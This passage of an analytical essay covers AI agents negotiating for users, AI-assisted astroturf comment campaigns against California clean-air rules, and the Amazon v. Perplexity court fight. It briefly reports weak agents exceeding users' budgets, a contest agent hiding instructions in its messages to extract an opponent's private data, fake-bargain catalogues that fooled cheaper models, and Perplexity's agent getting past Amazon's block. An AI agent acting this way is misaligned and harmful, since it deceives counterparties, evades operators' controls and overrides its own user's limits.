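In the survey, participants ranked what they had bought and sold in each of the four markets, without knowing which model had represented them. Twenty-eight had used Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.345). On a seven-point fairness scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku averaged 4.06.

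The sample is too small to show that people can't tell the difference. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the study could have missed a modest ability to notice. But these participants had an advantage over ordinary customers because they saw all four outcomes side by side, whereas someone who sells a ruby for $35 doesn't normally find out that another agent would have got $65.

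This is a problem for Krier's hope that competition will discipline the companies that provide agents. Users leave a bad agent only if they know it is bad. Although 46% of participants said they would pay for a service like this one, their ratings give little reason to think they would pay for the better model.

### Whether good instructions make up for a weak model

Some employees told their agents to be friendly, and others told them to bargain hard and open with a very low offer. Hard bargaining made no measurable difference to whether an item sold or to what buyers paid. Sellers whose agents bargained hard got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the difference fell to about $1, which is indistinguishable from zero.

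But people chose these instructions themselves, so those who asked for aggression may differ in other ways. In September 2026, Anthropic published a more controlled sequel, *Project Swap*, in which employees at six offices sent agents to exchange books. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* reports that, of the 201 employees' agents, half were told to be ruthless and half were also told to try to see that everyone left with a book. Ruthlessness added 0.02 points to a score based on Claude's ranking of the books, whereas running on Opus instead of Haiku added 0.12.

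Both effects may matter less than what an agent knows about its user. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortcomings to what agents didn't know about their users, and a more expensive model would still lack any information its user hadn't shared.

Instructions mattered more in other experiments. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that when Imas, Lee and Misra had people write prompts for agents that negotiated for them, the outcomes varied more than when people negotiated directly. In an MIT competition with more than 180,000 negotiations, one of the most effective agents hid instructions in its messages that made the opposing agent give away private information, according to Clubic. So "be aggressive"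 is probably just a poor instruction. A specialist who knows how these models fail can write a far better one, and a company is more likely than a tenant to employ such a specialist.

### Other contests between unequal agents

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had agents haggle over real products, from electronics to houses. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its user's budget, and the seller's agent knew the retail price and an estimated wholesale cost. With DeepSeek-R1 on both sides as the baseline, replacing the buyer's agent with a weaker model raised the price by 1.1% to 2.1%. Replacing the seller's agent cut the price by 6.9% to 14.1%. (The average payment was about $1.4 million, so these percentages mostly reflect property.)

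The weakest agents also disobeyed their users by going over budget, Qwen2.5-7B in 11.8% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 1.7%. A bigger budget also had drawbacks. Agents with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, and some told the seller their budget when asked and then paid more than the retail price.

Those models are now old. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, some of them newer, in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. It measured the surplus from each deal and how the two sides divided it. Against a seller using GPT-5.2, buyers kept 37.9% of the surplus when they also used GPT-5.2 and 35.2% when they used the smaller GPT-5-mini. Swapping the models, so that the seller had the weaker one, raised the buyer's share by about 17 points from that 35.2%. This implies that a seller with the weaker model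 loses roughly 14 points, while a buyer with it loses fewer than 3. Zhu and colleagues found the same imbalance. If it holds outside these simulations, a weak agent would do the most harm to people who are selling something, such as a car or their own labour.

Between companies, however, the more capable model did not always do better. Alibaba's top model, Qwen3-Max, was the weakest seller against other companies' top models. It kept only 27% of the surplus, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% as a seller. The split depended most on how patient each agent's prompt told it to be, and each side was told the other's setting. Liang and Xu therefore advise firms to choose the setting deliberately, but ordinary users are unlikely to know it exists.

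So people who choose an agent by general ability alone can't reliably get a better bargainer by paying more. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why. The agents in that study worked out early and accurately what the other side wanted, but didn't reliably use this to get better terms. The opening offers largely determined the final agreement. This fits Project Deal, where a high asking price helped sellers more than an aggressive manner did.

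### What a few dollars would add up to

Project Deal's price effects come to about 12% of the average price for buyers and 13% for sellers. The next table applies these rates, and those of Zhu and colleagues, to three invented cases. The results depend on three assumptions: the other side has a strong agent, the whole price is open to negotiation, and the percentages hold for much larger sums.

| Assumed case | Yearly loss at Project Deal's rate | Yearly loss at Zhu and colleagues' rate |
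|---|---|---|
| Buying 50 second-hand items at $20 each | $120 | $11 to $21 |
| Renting a flat at $2,000 a month | $2,900 | $260 to $500 |
| Earning a salary of $60,000 | $8,000 | $4,200 to $8,500 |

The salary figures and the higher rent figure are almost certainly too large. Landlords and employers can look up what others charge or pay, whereas a used ruby has no obvious price. Most of a salary is also never in dispute.

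A more realistic starting point is the bargaining range, the gap between the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulation in which agents run a business for a year, measures how much of this range each model keeps when it buys from suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% and Kimi K2.6 kept 60%, while accepting the first quote would have kept 50%.

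Suppose a landlord would accept $1,950 a month and a tenant would pay up to $2,050. They have $100 a month, or $1,200 a year, to bargain over. If the benchmark's shares carry over to rents, the tenant keeps $600 of that by accepting the first offer, about $715 with the weakest agent and about $973 with the strongest. Using the weakest agent instead of the strongest therefore costs the tenant $258 a year. For a job with $6,000 a year to bargain over, the same difference in skill costs the worker $1,290 a year until they negotiate again.

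### Why a representative for everyone may not equalise power

Even if every tenant had a capable and entirely loyal agent, the landlord could have one too, and would have far more reason to pay for a good one. A tenant with $258 a year at stake would be foolish to spend $1,000 on a better agent, but a landlord with 1,000 such tenants has $258,000 a year at stake and can spread the cost of one better agent across all of them.

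That money could pay for specialized training. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes training a small model, with 30 billion parameters, to sell. The training raised its share of the available surplus from 5% to 70% and reduced its sales below cost from 15% of cases to none. A firm that conducts the same kind of negotiation thousands of times has the data and the motive to train an agent this way.

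Together, the tenants also have $258,000 at stake, so they could afford an equally good agent if they pooled their money. But pooling it is itself the kind of collective action problem that agents are supposed to help with.

AI agents could widen the advantage that large companies already have from hiring better lawyers than their customers can. At present a company relies on human negotiators, and even its best one gets tired and might be outwitted. Extra computing power may not be limited in the same way. Organisations also have trouble sharing information among their staff and keeping them to one purpose, and they could design their agents to do both. Even if a law gave everyone the same model, a landlord's agents could act as a unit while the tenants' agents were still working out a common position for a thousand people who want different things. Much the same applies to a citizen facing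 a government department.

The argument concerns relative power, and it could be right even if every tenant gets a better deal than today.

### Whether the returns to quality flatten

A stronger agent can only win terms that both sides would accept, and the range of those terms depends on each side's alternatives. If a similar flat is available nearby for $2,000 and the tenant's agent finds it, which even a cheap agent can probably do, the landlord's agent is unlikely to get $2,050, however clever it is. Where alternatives are scarce, as in a town with a single large employer, the range is wide and an agent's skill matters more.

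Liang and Xu found that, for some purposes, upgrading from a weak model to a mid-range one helps much more than upgrading from a mid-range model to one of the best. The oldest and weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the best models. The mid-range models also achieved 96.4% of the possible joint gain, close to the best models' 98.9%.

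The two sides still compete over how to divide the gains from a deal, though, and a small lead over the other side can continue to help. The 21-point spread in *E-Commerce Bench* is between fairly recent models, almost all of which close nearly every deal. As agents improve, the benefits of basic competence seem to level off sooner than the benefits of being better than an opponent. If so, people with cheap agents would avoid the worst mistakes but still get the worse side of many bargains.

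### Whether cheap models suffice

Many disputes depend more on rules and persistence than on bargaining skill. If a landlord has missed the legal deadline for returning a deposit, the tenant's agent has to find the rule, write a letter and follow up. Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that a "good-enough" tier of agents may serve most everyday purposes where the gains from better models taper off.

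A small model can also outperform a large one at a task it was trained for. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buyers against a seller that rarely makes concessions. A specially trained 30-billion-parameter model closed a deal in 40% of attempts, while GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, did so in 6.6%. Landlords can train models too, but a tenants' union or consumer group would need to train such a model only once and could then share it with all its members.

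Cheap models do worse when somebody is trying to deceive them. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026) reports a November 2026 test in which Slobodan Manić, of the publication No Hacks, asked nine models to choose Christmas presents from invented catalogues. Some catalogues contained a fake bargain with perfect reviews and a price a quarter or a fifth of the normal one. Claude Opus 5.5 never chose the fake in 360 attempts, while Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it in 216, or 60%. Across all nine models, the rate was 19% when the user stated no preference and 53% when the user asked for the best value. Manić called the models directly, without any extra checks that the companies' own apps may have, and nobody bought anything real. Still, the gap between two current models from one company is much wider here than in Project Deal, and the people most likely to use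 the cheaper model can least afford to lose the money.

### Compared with having nobody

Most people now negotiate their rent, bank account and phone contract alone or, more often, don't negotiate them at all. La Nación's *Economía del comportamiento* calls the profit that companies make from this the "rent of inertia". In the United States the average savings account pays 0.4% a year, while some online banks pay between 3.3% and 5%. Moving $10,000 from an account that pays 0.4% to one that pays 3.3% earns an extra $290 a year. An agent needs no bargaining skill to do this, because it only has to check the rates and fill in the forms. The gain is larger than the $258 that the weaker agent cost the tenant.

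Agents have begun to do this kind of work, including tasks for which few people would hire a lawyer. The essay *The Dot and the Swarm* describes how Muse noticed that its user's airline credit was about to expire and, when the user asked, contacted the airline to request an extension.

The gains will probably shrink as more people have agents. Banks fund loans with cheap deposits and would have to raise money another way if agents moved those deposits. *The Dot and the Swarm* predicts that agents asking for better deals will overwhelm customer service departments, and companies could respond with stronger agents. The tenant's $115 gain from a weak agent also assumes that the landlord behaves as before. In *E-Commerce Bench* the suppliers follow six fixed patterns of behaviour, so the benchmark can't show whether a weak agent still beats having none once the other side has upgraded.

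*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that people with weaker agents will lose to people with stronger ones, and leaves open whether this is any worse than existing inequality. It points out that online platforms already have great power over their users, and that agents could reduce that power. The remedies it discusses include a basic agent service for everyone and credentials that would let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. Somebody would have to grade the agents for credentials to work, and they would protect a tenant with a weaker agent only if the landlord had to accept them.

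No law does this yet, but developers are starting to write their own rules. Clubic, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how to defend a client without crushing the other side, and is preparing negotiating standards for its agents. If Anthropic adopts them, the company that sells a tenant an agent will also decide how hard that agent may bargain.

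## Mass comments against a clean-air rule in Southern California

A 2025 campaign against two clean-air rules in Southern California had much more at stake than the village or Anthropic's staff market, which involved small sums and friendly participants. A consultant hired CiviClick, a company that sells software for mass political messaging, and the regulator received more than 20,000 opposing emails before its board rejected the rules. Nobody has shown that AI agents, or AI of any kind, wrote those emails. The case still tests part of the dispersal argument, because wealthy interests as well as ordinary residents can benefit when comments are easy to produce.

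### The rules and the vote

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its proposed Rules 1111 and 1121 would have moved households from gas furnaces and water heaters towards electric heat pumps, though people could still have bought gas heaters. The targets were for heat pumps to make up 30% of heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036 (Takemura, *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*). Manufacturers would have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold, and would probably have passed the cost on to customers.

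The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 deaths and save $25 billion in health costs between 2027 and 2053. The savings come to about $54 a year for each resident, which gives few people much reason to write to a regulator, while a gas utility has far more at stake.

Opponents had won concessions before the emails arrived. An earlier version of the rules would have required all new furnaces and water heaters to be zero-emission by a certain date, according to Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California’s boldest clean-air plan in decades*. It would have cut emissions of smog-forming nitrogen oxides by 10 tons a day, compared with 6 tons in the final version. The Southern California Gas Company (SoCalGas) and its allies also encouraged mayors and other officials to testify, send letters and pass resolutions against the rules.

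The public affairs consultant Matt Klink ran the email campaign. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said in a sponsored Campaigns and Elections interview, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, that the campaign produced more than 20,000 messages. The company had contacted over half a million people to get them. On 6 June 2025 the board rejected the rules 7 to 5 and sent them back to a committee, which has no published timetable for reconsidering them.

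### What the district and the newspaper found

Some of the emails looked odd to the district's staff. One thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule his agency had written. Several came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and got five replies. Two confirmed they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about the one sent in their name.

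Five replies are weak evidence about 20,000 emails. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of senders who would deny writing them could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, or roughly 3,000 to 19,000 emails. They probably weren't, because someone who discovers a forged email in their name has more reason to reply than someone who sent a real one. The district drew no conclusion about the batch as a whole.

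In February 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* made the check public and attributed the emails to an "AI-powered" platform. After publication, Clevinger told the newspaper that AI had not written this campaign's letters, though other CiviClick campaigns were using the company's AI writing tool. He suggested that the three people who denied sending anything might have forgotten. Citing confidentiality agreements, he would not explain how CiviClick had produced the comments or found the people whose names were on them.

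According to Wilkins, in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative*, CiviClick advertises an automatic message generator that randomises the text and offers unlimited subject lines. That isn't evidence that CiviClick used the tool in this campaign, and ordinary software can also put a stranger's name on a form letter. Whether residents consented is a separate question from whether AI wrote the letters, because a resident could have knowingly approved an AI-written letter or never seen a human-written one sent in their name.

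Klink has not said who paid. He is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of SoCalGas. That makes it plausible that the gas industry paid, but the firm has more than 100 clients and Klink also runs a separate business.

### Where the inquiries stand

In February 2026, environmental and health groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney, Nathan Hochman, to investigate the campaign. In March, a letter from 22 state and local elected officials extended the request to three more district attorneys and to a similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*. ("Astroturf" is fake grassroots support.) No formal investigation had begun when Takemura reported on the case that spring,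 and no prosecutor appears to have announced one by early December 2026.

A prosecutor with the power to demand CiviClick's logs, contracts and contact lists could learn most of what is still unknown, including how much of the text AI wrote, who agreed to send it and who paid. Those records would not show whether the emails changed the vote.

### Whether the emails changed the vote

The vote would have been tied if one of the seven opponents had switched sides, and the rules would have had a majority if two had. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision, since an agenda item usually attracts no more than a handful of comments. Klink went further in the sponsored interview and credited CiviClick with making "the ultimate difference", but consultants who sell campaigns benefit from such claims.

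The board had many other reasons to hesitate, and Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* mentions several. The local US attorney, Bill Essayli, had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. A federal appeals court had already struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many of the opponents worried about the cost of new appliances. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules. Some board members are county supervisors, so objections from local governments may have mattered more to them than emails did.

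The emails could have swung a vote this close, but so could almost anything else on that list.

### Why the number of comments once carried information

In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, explains that giving the government an opinion used to take some effort, which officials could treat as a sign of how much the issue mattered. If AI reduces that effort to zero, officials lose that sign.

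Economists call this a costly signal. Suppose writing a letter takes a resident *c* in time and effort, and the resident writes only if the issue matters to them more than *c*. The board can then infer from each letter that at least one person cares more than *c*. As *c* approaches zero, the board can infer only that the sender is not completely indifferent. If software sends the letter without the resident's knowledge, the board can infer nothing about the resident.

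Suppose a board wants to know whether a rule is widely hated or only mildly unpopular. When a letter takes an evening to write, a hated rule might bring 200 letters and a mildly unpopular rule only 10, so 200 letters are strong evidence that people hate the rule. A paid campaign removes this difference. Klink said that CiviClick had guaranteed its results in advance and met its targets early. If a contractor can promise 20,000 emails, the board will receive 20,000 either way. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other, so a guaranteed total should not change the board's mind.

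The 20,000 emails equal about 0.12% of the district's residents, and at most about 4% of the people CiviClick contacted. They are weak evidence because they were ordered, not because the percentages are small. The board could learn more from two hundred handwritten letters that nobody had ordered, even though they would come from only 0.001% of residents. The 4% is also hard to interpret as a measure of opinion, since Klink said that CiviClick knew which people would respond to its message.

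Mass comment campaigns are much older than language models. The civil liberties group Oakland Privacy points out that advocates have long sent bulk emails by the thousand or even the million, some legitimate and some not. Supporters of clean-air rules also run such campaigns. Earthjustice's *Tell Bay Area air regulators to protect home appliance rules*, for example, asks readers to send a letter. Officials can recognise identical letters and treat them as something like a petition. AI can word every letter differently, which hides their common origin and makes each one look individually written. Staff can't easily sort them by hand, since reading 20,000 emails at a minute each would take one employee more than eight working weeks.

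Most of the effort in the CiviClick campaign probably went into reaching people rather than writing. Clevinger described "grueling work" to reach half a million people from the company's database. A tenants' association with an AI agent could draft 20,000 different letters in an afternoon, but it would still have to find thousands of people and persuade them to sign. A dishonest campaign needs only a list of names, so easier writing helps it more than an honest one, unless someone checks that the people named agreed to sign.

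Forged comments also reduce the value of genuine ones. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Planning Magazine that all comments become less credible as AI comments multiply. If boards began to ignore emailed comments, SoCalGas would still have lobbyists and friendly mayors, while a resident with asthma may have no other way to be heard.

### The Bay Area and North Carolina

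The Bay Area's regulator adopted rules in 2023 to gradually replace gas water heaters and furnaces with electric ones. The Common Sense Coalition, organised by a business association called the Bay Area Council, then used the platform Speak4 to email the regulator's board. Speak4 advertises letters customised by AI, but the business group denied using AI. Ten people told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that they had not written the letters sent under their names.

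Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, counts at least 85 letters sent through a software company that the council had paid. Chevron, an oil company and council member, gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The council did not answer questions about what the money was for. Some of the emails date from 2025, before Chevron's payment, so the payment can't be treated as the price of the campaign.

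In spring 2026 the regulator's staff recommended a one-year delay to the water-heater rule, which would eventually affect 2.8 million households. The delay would move the rule's start to January 2028, according to iEnergeia's Greek report *Σκάνδαλο με επιστολές AI για τους θερμοσίφωνες αερίου*, which expected a final vote in November. Staff had taken note of the objections, but there were other possible reasons for a delay, as there were in Southern California. If the emails did have an effect, a campaign may need only a few dozen, rather than 20,000, to influence a body that rarely hears from anyone.

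In North Carolina, emails sent through CiviClick supported a gas pipeline. Two county commissioners replied to some that appeared to come from constituents and learned that those people hadn't sent them. Replying is a good way to verify a few emails, but few officials could do it for thousands.

All three campaigns served the interests of gas companies. But journalists and environmental groups went looking for fossil-fuel campaigns, so these cases can't show what share of forged comments comes from industry.

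### Individuals who use AI for themselves

Ordinary people can use the same technology to take part in decisions when the process would otherwise be too difficult for them. *SB 1159* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI comments, notes that AI helps people draft comments, prepare testimony and request public records. This help may matter most to people with disabilities.

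Hannah and Paul George, two residents of Kent, started the British service Objector after opposing the conversion of a nearby building into a mosque. They estimated that they had spent hundreds of hours on the planning system. Objector, which offers objections "in minutes", scans a planning application for grounds to object, ranks them as high, medium or low impact, and writes letters and speeches.

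This transfers power to individuals, but it is the power to block. People who live near a proposed block of flats know about it and have a reason to object. The people who might have lived there usually don't know that yet, so no agent is writing letters for them. Experts quoted in the British press warned that such objections could halt the planning system.

Insurance appeals and lawsuits differ from public comments because someone has to decide each case on its merits. Ten thousand other appeals don't make a patient's appeal stronger. The effort of appealing is therefore mainly a barrier, and reducing that effort should help people with good cases who would otherwise give up.

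Suppose an insurer refuses to pay a $600 claim, and the patient would pay $400 to avoid the trouble of appealing. The appeal is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 400 ÷ 600, or about 67%. If an AI agent reads the policy and drafts the appeal, and the patient would pay only $50 to avoid the trouble that remains, the threshold falls to about 8%. A patient with an even chance of winning now appeals, and is $250 better off on average. A patient with a one-in-ten chance also appeals, but will probably lose and use up a reviewer's time.

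Here too, the effort required usefully kept out weak cases, but it also kept out strong ones from people who were ill, busy or poor at writing. The same is true for tenants who sue for a deposit without a lawyer. But an agent may invent a precedent, and these tenants would have trouble noticing. A better measure of whether AI has made people more powerful is whether those who use it win more often than people with similar cases who don't, and whether they still win after insurers and landlords start using it too. A rise in appeals or lawsuits would not be enough to show this.

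More filings also make other people wait longer. The vice mayor of Vacaville, California, said AI-generated public records requests were slowing the city's replies to other residents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). The village had the same problem with meeting requests.

### California's new law

Cabaldon wrote Senate Bill 1159 in response to the CiviClick case. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), has four main parts.

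1. AI systems do not count as "persons" or "members of the public" under the state's laws on open meetings, public records and rule-making.
2. Nobody may knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency.
3. People may use AI for their own comments and requests, provided that the volume and frequency are reasonably consistent with ordinary participation.
4. Agencies may use a "disclosure verification tool" to check whether AI is present.

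The law might not have applied to the campaign that inspired it, because its ban covers only false representation by AI, and Clevinger denies that CiviClick used AI to write the emails. Forging a comment with ordinary software would not break this law, though it may break others. CiviClick supports the law and says it already complies. The section containing the ban sets no penalty of its own.

The verification tools won't help much with emails either. An earlier law requires large AI developers to let people check whether images, video or audio came from their systems, but agencies mostly need to check text.

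The limit on volume could affect honest users. The First Amendment Coalition, a free-speech group, objected that reporters and researchers sometimes send the same request to agencies across the state to find out how common a practice is. An AI agent makes that kind of investigation feasible for a small newsroom or a residents' group, but because the law doesn't define "ordinary participation," an official who dislikes the request could argue that its volume isn't ordinary.

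### Other remedies and whom they would exclude

Any check on comments puts somebody in charge of deciding which ones count, and most checks also discourage some genuine people.

| Remedy | What officials learn | Who may drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Whether a real person sent the comment | People without documents, or with reason to hide their names |
| Asking for a ZIP code | Where the sender claims to live | Hardly anyone, including forgers |
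| Contacting a sample | Roughly how many comments are genuine | Nobody, unless officials ignore people who don't reply |
| Charging a fee | Who will pay | People with little money |
| Citizens' panel | What a cross-section of residents thinks after hearing the evidence | People who can't spare the time, and everyone not drawn |

Both California regulators are considering replacing email with a website for comments, where they could check that senders are human. Identity checks would stop the crudest forgeries, but California's open-meetings law for local government lets people comment under an alias or without giving a name or address. A tenant who criticises a powerful landlord may need that protection. Identity checks also wouldn't stop real people from sending comments by clicking a button without much thought.

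Sampling requires much less effort from the public, and the district's attempt failed mainly because so few people replied. To estimate the share of forged comments to within five percentage points, the district would need about 385 replies. At its response rate of 2.9%, it would have to contact more than 13,000 people. It would need fewer replies just to detect forgery. If 5% of the comments were forged and the replies were representative, 60 replies would have a 95% chance of including at least one forgery. Phoning people within days of their comment, instead of emailing them much later, would probably bring more replies and make it harder to claim that they had forgotten commenting.

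A fee would again make sending a message evidence of concern, but people's willingness to pay also depends on their wealth. California considered a similar fee for public records requests. Assemblymember Blanca Pacheco proposed letting agencies charge $22 to $66 an hour for requests that officials considered commercial, so a request that took ten hours could have cost $660. Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmaker rolls back new public records barriers after fierce opposition* (2026) reports that she dropped the fees after an outcry, although her bill would have exempted many journalists and academics. The final law extends the response deadline for all requesters from ten calendar days to ten business days.

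Citizens' panels would avoid the counting problem, because nobody could influence the result by sending more emails. An agency would draw residents by lottery, pay them for their time, let them hear both sides and ask for their judgement. If 60% of residents would support a rule after hearing the evidence, a random panel of 100 would have a majority for it about 97% of the time. In practice, the people who accept the invitation differ from those who refuse, and a panel costs too much for routine decisions. SoCalGas and the Sierra Club would also shift their efforts from mass emails to influencing the choice of expert witnesses, and whoever chose the witnesses would have considerable power over the result.

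## Amazon, the banks and whether users may send an agent

The argument that agents disperse power depends on websites, banks and public bodies being willing to deal with them. That condition was met in the village and in Anthropic's staff market because the organisers wanted agents to take part. Amazon and several of the largest American banks want to decide which agents may enter, and in autumn 2026 they blocked many of them. In August, a federal appeals court had ruled that when someone sends an agent to Amazon, the law against hacking probably treats that person, and not the agent's maker, as the visitor. The ruling made that law less useful for keeping agents out, but left several other ways to do so.

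### How Perplexity's agent shops on Amazon

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which includes an optional agent, the Assistant. Suppose a user asks the Assistant to buy a kettle on Amazon. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) describes a process that goes roughly like this.

1. The browser on the user's computer opens Amazon's website, where the user has an account.
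2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for the next step, such as opening a product page.
4. The browser follows them and requests the next page from Amazon.

Only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon's servers. McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026) explained this to the court in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, on behalf of several digital-rights and technology groups.

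Browsers normally identify themselves to each website in a line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant in this string, which made it hard for Amazon to tell an agent from a human customer. Kaba (2025), writing for Amazon in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser.

According to Kaba, in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a handful of Amazon accounts it managed itself, and it agreed to stop when Amazon objected. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet. Within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past it, according to PPC Land's summary of Amazon's complaint. The companies still dispute whether Perplexity changed the identifying text on purpose.

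Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity responded that its Comet browser kept passwords on users' own machines and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads".

### Who was visiting Amazon

To win under the federal law, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of losses in a year. The case depended on whether a visit by Perplexity's agent counted as a visit by the customer, who had permission to use the store, or by Perplexity, which Amazon had told to stay away.

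On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies until the case is decided, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. Chesney reasoned that a customer's permission to enter an account does not replace Amazon's permission. She also refused Perplexity's request that Amazon post a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's losses if the order proved wrong, PPC Land reported. The order never took effect, because the appeals court suspended it on 17 March (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

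Amazon argued on appeal that Perplexity's servers choose each step, so Perplexity itself is entering the store. It relied on an earlier case about Power Ventures, a company that let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. Power had caused messages to go out on Facebook with its users' consent, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The appeals court held Power liable. Perplexity instead compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card number without Apple being considered a visitor to the store.

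On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, sided with Perplexity. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. Smith interpreted that word to mean a person or a company, which excludes the Assistant because it is a tool. Perplexity is a company, but the court found that receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not by itself amount to accessing Amazon's computers. "It is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers, with the help of the Assistant," Smith wrote. The Power Ventures decision didn't settle the question because the court had only assumed in that case that the company had accessed Facebook.

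The judges also worried that, under Amazon's reading of the law, customers who asked Perplexity to shop on Amazon might be accomplices to unauthorised access, and an ordinary purchase could become a federal crime. When a criminal law is ambiguous, American courts prefer the reading that favours the accused.

Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the judges either. Amazon had warned that the Assistant might miss the best price or delivery option, but customers had chosen to use the Assistant. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider on 18 August, according to Yona, and the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

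### How much the ruling protects other agents

Smith wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The court judged only that Amazon was unlikely to win under two hacking laws, given the evidence so far and how Comet was built.

How Comet works matters because other popular agents work differently. The law firm Cooley warns that agents face more legal risk if they don't go through the user's own computer. Each of OpenAI's dots has its own computer in the cloud. Meta runs Muse inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. If that machine runs in a data centre, Muse can reach Amazon without going through anything the user owns, and a court could decide that Meta, rather than the user, was visiting the site. The ruling would then protect agents that stop when the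 user closes the laptop more than those that keep working overnight.

Thirteen months after Amazon sued, no court has issued a final ruling on whether Perplexity broke the law. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed parts of the new complaint but let Amazon pursue its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

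### What websites can still do

A footnote in the opinion says that Amazon may still control access through its terms of service. Such terms can be enough to block data collection even when it isn't hacking. The data company hiQ won an appeals ruling that collecting public profiles from LinkedIn was not hacking, but a lower court then found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, hiQ eventually agreed to a judgment that included $500,000 in damages and, separately, a permanent injunction. The firm adds that websites can also sue for unfair competition or for interference with their property.

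Terms of service bind customers as well as companies. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the ruling as better than the one it replaced. In comments added to the same article, the law professor Eric Goldman asked what it means for Perplexity's users. If the user is the visitor, the user is also the one who breaks the website's rules. Amazon is unlikely to sue a customer over a small purchase, but it can close the customer's account.

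Websites can also use software to block agents, for example by detecting automated visitors or limiting how many pages one visitor may open. A block takes effect at once, and the agent's maker then has to go to court or find a way round it.

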